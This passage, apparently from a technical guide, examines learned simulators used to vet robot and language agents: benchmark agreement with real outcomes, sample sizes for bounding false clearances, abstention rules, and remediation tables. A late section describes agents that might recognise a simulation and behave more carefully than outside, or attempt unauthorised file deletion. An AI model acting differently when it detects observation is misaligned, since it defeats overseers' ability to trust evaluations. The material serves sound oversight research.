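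The best score was 87.2%, from Wan 2.1, a video generator that follows written instructions instead of motor commands. But it completed only 58% of tasks under normal instructions. A simulator that showed every attempt failing would score 100%, so the overseer needs both numbers. Yang and colleagues also assumed that the altered commands would fail and did not run them on a robot. If a weak grip sometimes holds, some of the successes they counted as false were correct.

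### Agreement over whole episodes

The researchers behind *GigaWorld-1* checked whether simulated episodes reached the same result as real ones. They chained 324,000 generated video segments into complete episodes of about 20 to 30 segments each, with the policy choosing its commands from the generated images. People then graded each episode:

- 3: the right outcome and good video
- 2: the right outcome, but distorted objects or unrealistic motion
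- 1: the wrong outcome, but stable video
- 0: the wrong outcome and badly distorted video

Some automatic measures tracked these grades well. The consistency of the main objects in the simulator's videos had a correlation of 0.88 with the grades. Background consistency had a correlation of −0.45, because a frozen video has a perfectly consistent background but doesn't respond to any commands.

An AI judge trained to reproduce human grades matched them exactly 87.8% of the time and came within one grade 99.2% of the time. The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because grades 1 and 2 are only one apart but differ on whether the simulator got the outcome right.

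On four tasks, the finished GigaWorld-1 simulator followed real success rates more closely than three entries from a public competition, which often overestimated success. Its developers say its predictions are still too optimistic for failures that involve contact. They also report that its average score on six video measures was 14.9% higher than that of a strong general video model (0.683 compared with 0.595), which doesn't mean that it predicted 14.9% more outcomes correctly.

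### How, where and when policies fail

*WorldFailBench* examines how policies fail as well as how often they succeed. The researchers ran five policies on 20 tasks, 50 times each, in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots, and repeated the runs in seven learned simulators. Experts labelled every failure by type and by the stage at which it happened. A planning failure means the robot tried to do the wrong thing, such as grasping the basket instead of the cloth, while an execution failure means it tried to do the right thing but, for example, dropped the cloth.

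The researchers also ran the policies a second time in RoboTwin itself. The first row of the table compares these two sets of reference runs, so it shows roughly how well a perfect simulator would do.

| Simulator | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failures at each stage | Error in failure types (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, second run | 0.94 | 0.90 | 6.1 |
| DW05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 15.9 |
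| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 18.4 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.17 | 0.10 | 17.1 |
| A2World | 0.04 | −0.06 | 21.1 |
| BWM | 0.04 | 0.05 | 23.6 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.08 | −0.05 | 33.5 |
| DreamDojo | −0.31 | −0.12 | 22.4 |

Even DW05, which was the best at comparing success rates, could barely predict which policies fail at which stage. In a task that required arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference runs and while placing a block in 16%. DreamDojo predicted 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on that prediction would work on the policy's placing, although it failed far more often at grasping.

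These correlations are far below the 0.88 that Yin and colleagues reported for their simulator trained on robot play, possibly because all seven simulators learned these tasks from expert recordings alone. But the two studies also used different robots, tasks and policies, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

The third test is meant to find the conditions under which a policy stops working. The researchers moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and picked 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions between which the success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. They then ran each condition again with new random seeds and used only the new results. This precaution is worth copying, because when pairs are chosen for a large difference, part of that difference is usually due to chance.

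Across the seven simulators and 60 pairs, 400 of 420 predictions (95.2%) underestimated the change. Turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four simulators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

Some of the errors were pessimistic. When the researchers turned a book from 40 to 50 degrees in LIBERO, a policy's success rate fell from 100% to 70%, while three simulators predicted 0% at both angles. Such a simulator would produce no false clearances in that task, but it would be useless there. Results for one task also don't carry over well to another. On a real humanoid robot, A2World's stage correlation was 0.47 for sweeping up rubbish and 0.05 for collecting clothes.

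In the vase task, the equivalent is to find the distance and speed at which the arm starts to knock the vase over, and test the simulator on passes just either side of that threshold. A test set of only very safe and very dangerous passes would miss the errors that matter most.

### How many unsafe runs the test needs

Suppose the simulator catches every one of n unsafe runs. If its true false-clearance rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n, assuming independent runs. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

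$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Unsafe runs, all caught | Upper limit on the false-clearance rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A simulator that catches all 60 unsafe runs could still have a false-clearance rate of nearly 5%. If the arm later makes 10,000 attempts and 2% of them would break the vase, a simulator with that rate would miss about 10 of those 200 breaks. If the simulator misses one of the 60 runs, the upper limit on its false-clearance rate rises to 7.7%.

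Only unsafe runs count towards the 60. A careless agent that breaks the plastic vase in 30% of attempts reaches that number in about 200 attempts, while one that breaks it in 2% needs about 3,000, or 9 to 15 hours at the robot speeds mentioned earlier. The monitor has to be off during these runs because it would prevent some of the accidents. The overseer replays the commands through the simulator afterwards.

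The stopping rule in the collection plan doesn't replace this test, because it limits the rate of falls, which also depends on how careful the agent is. An agent that breaks the vase in 0.5% of attempts has a 36% chance of completing the required 203 attempts without a fall, even if the simulator clears everything.

The limit of 5% applies only to agents like those tested. The vase specification has four groups of agents, so the test needs 60 unsafe runs from each group, or 240 in total. Runs by the same agent may not be independent. If the 60 runs come from six agents and the simulator tends to be right or wrong about an agent as a whole, the effective sample size is closer to six. Success on all six agents is compatible with failure on up to 39% of such agents. One run from each of 60 agents is therefore stronger evidence than ten runs from each of six.

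Retesting weakens the evidence too. A simulator that wrongly clears 5% of unsafe runs on average has a 4.6% chance of catching all 60 in the test. A developer who tests ten such versions has a 38% chance of finding at least one that passes and can be submitted, assuming independent results. The overseer should keep a final set of agents that nobody has used to choose or adjust the simulator.

### When the simulator should abstain

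A simulator can clear an action, block it, or abstain. Abstaining hands the decision to a person or makes the arm fall back on a cautious policy. The simulator should abstain when its prediction is unreliable, but that is hard to detect.

One sign is disagreement within an ensemble. Suppose five simulators predict the chance that a movement will break the vase:

| Movement | Five predictions | Average | Response |
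|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pass | 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 1.5% | 1.0% | Clear |
| Unusual angle | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 4% | 0.9% | Abstain |
| Pass over an unseen slippery patch | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.1% | Clear, wrongly |

A 2% limit on the average prediction would allow all three movements. Abstaining whenever any member predicts more than 2% catches the second, but the predictions contain no sign of a problem with the third.

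Ensembles are also expensive for video simulators, which can have billions of parameters. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, trained a single model to estimate its own uncertainty. A small additional network reads the video model's internal features. For each small piece of the compressed image, it predicts the probability q that the error will stay below a chosen threshold. In one version, training minimises the Brier score,

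$$(q-y)^2,$$

where y is 1 if the piece was accurate and 0 if not. This rewards honest probabilities. If similar pieces are accurate 70% of the time, a prediction of 0.7 has an average score of 0.21, while a prediction of 1 has a worse score of 0.30.

The model's confidence should be calibrated, so that about 80% of the pieces given 80% confidence are accurate. It was close to calibrated on test recordings from the same robot dataset. But a model can be perfectly calibrated without separating good predictions from bad ones, by giving every piece a confidence equal to its average accuracy. In two versions of the method, the correlations between confidence and error were −0.37 and −0.17. Confidence tended to be lower where error was higher, as it should be, but both correlations are too weak to rely on for a single decision.

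Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 real robot attempts with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper attachments. In the examples they show, the model marked distorted areas as uncertain. These changes mostly affected the camera image, but an overseer also worries about agents that move in unfamiliar ways. The theoretical guarantee holds only for data like the training data.

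A simulator can be well calibrated on slow passes and confidently wrong about fast ones, so the overseer needs a reason to abstain that doesn't depend on the simulator's confidence. Under the coverage comparison, the simulator abstains when the recordings contain hardly any similar combinations of state and command, however confident it is. This check fails when the sensors can't detect the unfamiliar feature, such as a slippery patch that looks like the rest of the floor. Another sensor would address this, as would a speed limit low enough that a slip does no harm.

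The overseer should use one set of held-out agents to choose the thresholds for abstaining and another to measure false clearances. The overseer should also report the share of runs on which the simulator abstains, because a simulator that always abstains makes no false clearances.

### Whether the agent behaves the same in the simulator

Every prediction about an agent in control also assumes that it acts in the simulator as it would outside. The three success rates that Li and colleagues measured for language agents make it possible to check this:

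$$\text{predicted}-\text{real}=(\text{predicted}-\text{replayed})+(\text{replayed}-\text{real}).$$

The first bracket is the simulator's error on the commands it received. The second is the effect of the agent giving different commands in the simulator. For GPT-4o-mini in TextWorld, the signed error is only 3 percentage points because errors of +31 and −28 points nearly cancel out.

An agent can behave differently in a simulator without realising it is in one. A blurred image may confuse a robot policy, and a wrong reply may send a language agent to the wrong room. But a capable agent might also recognise the simulation, for example because an object vanishes or a website's responses are too neat, and behave more carefully than it would outside. The overseer could then approve an unsafe agent even if the simulator predicted every command's result correctly. Replaying real commands can't detect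 this, because the agent chose those commands outside the simulator.

A direct check is to start the agent many times from the same recorded situation, half in the reference environment and half in the simulator, and compare what it does. Suppose a software agent tries to delete files without permission in 6 of 100 runs in a sandbox and in none of 100 simulated runs. If it were equally likely to try this in both, the chance of all six attempts falling in the sandbox would be about 1.4%. The overseer should investigate this difference before trusting any simulated result.

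To find the cause, the overseer can replace the simulator's replies with real ones and leave the rest of the simulation unchanged. If the attempts to delete files return, the simulator's replies were the cause. If they don't, the agent may be reacting to something else in the set-up, such as its instructions. This check can miss an agent that also recognises the sandbox, because it could behave well in both places. Some of the comparison runs should therefore come from ordinary supervised work.

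Whether the agent can recognise a simulation matters much less when a monitor checks single actions. The agent proposes the action in the real world, and the simulator only predicts its result, so the agent never acts inside the simulation. Recognition matters again if the monitor lets the agent continue in the simulator for many steps before deciding whether to allow the action.

### What to do about each warning sign

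The overseer should withhold the use in the last column until the simulator passes a new test on fresh agents.

| Warning sign | Data to add | Use to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Low one-step error, but long rollouts go wrong | Complete episodes, including what follows each contact | Predictions longer than the tested length |
| Good results on held-out episodes, poor ones on held-out agents | Recordings from more training runs and more kinds of agent | Judging agents that contributed no data |
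| Correct ranking, but overestimated success | Natural failures of weak and noisy agents | Approving an agent by its predicted success rate |
| Success predicted for commands that really fail | Failed and successful attempts from the same starting positions | Clearing actions |
| Correct success rate, but wrong failure types or stages | Attempts that fail in the missing ways and at the missing stages | Deciding which skill to improve |
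| Predictions that barely change when the scene does | Attempts on both sides of the point where the agent starts to fail | Approving an agent for new conditions |
| Success underestimated everywhere | Successful attempts in the same environment | Blocking actions without human review |
| Confident predictions that are wrong | Recordings of that situation, with an extra sensor if the cause is invisible | Clearing actions because confidence is high |
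| Frequent abstention for one group | Recordings of that group in the unfamiliar states | Unsupervised operation of that group |
| Too few unsafe runs, or runs from too few agents | More unsafe runs in the enclosure, from more agents | Clearing actions for that group |
| Different behaviour inside and outside the simulator | Supervised real rollouts of the same agent | Approving an agent from simulated rollouts |
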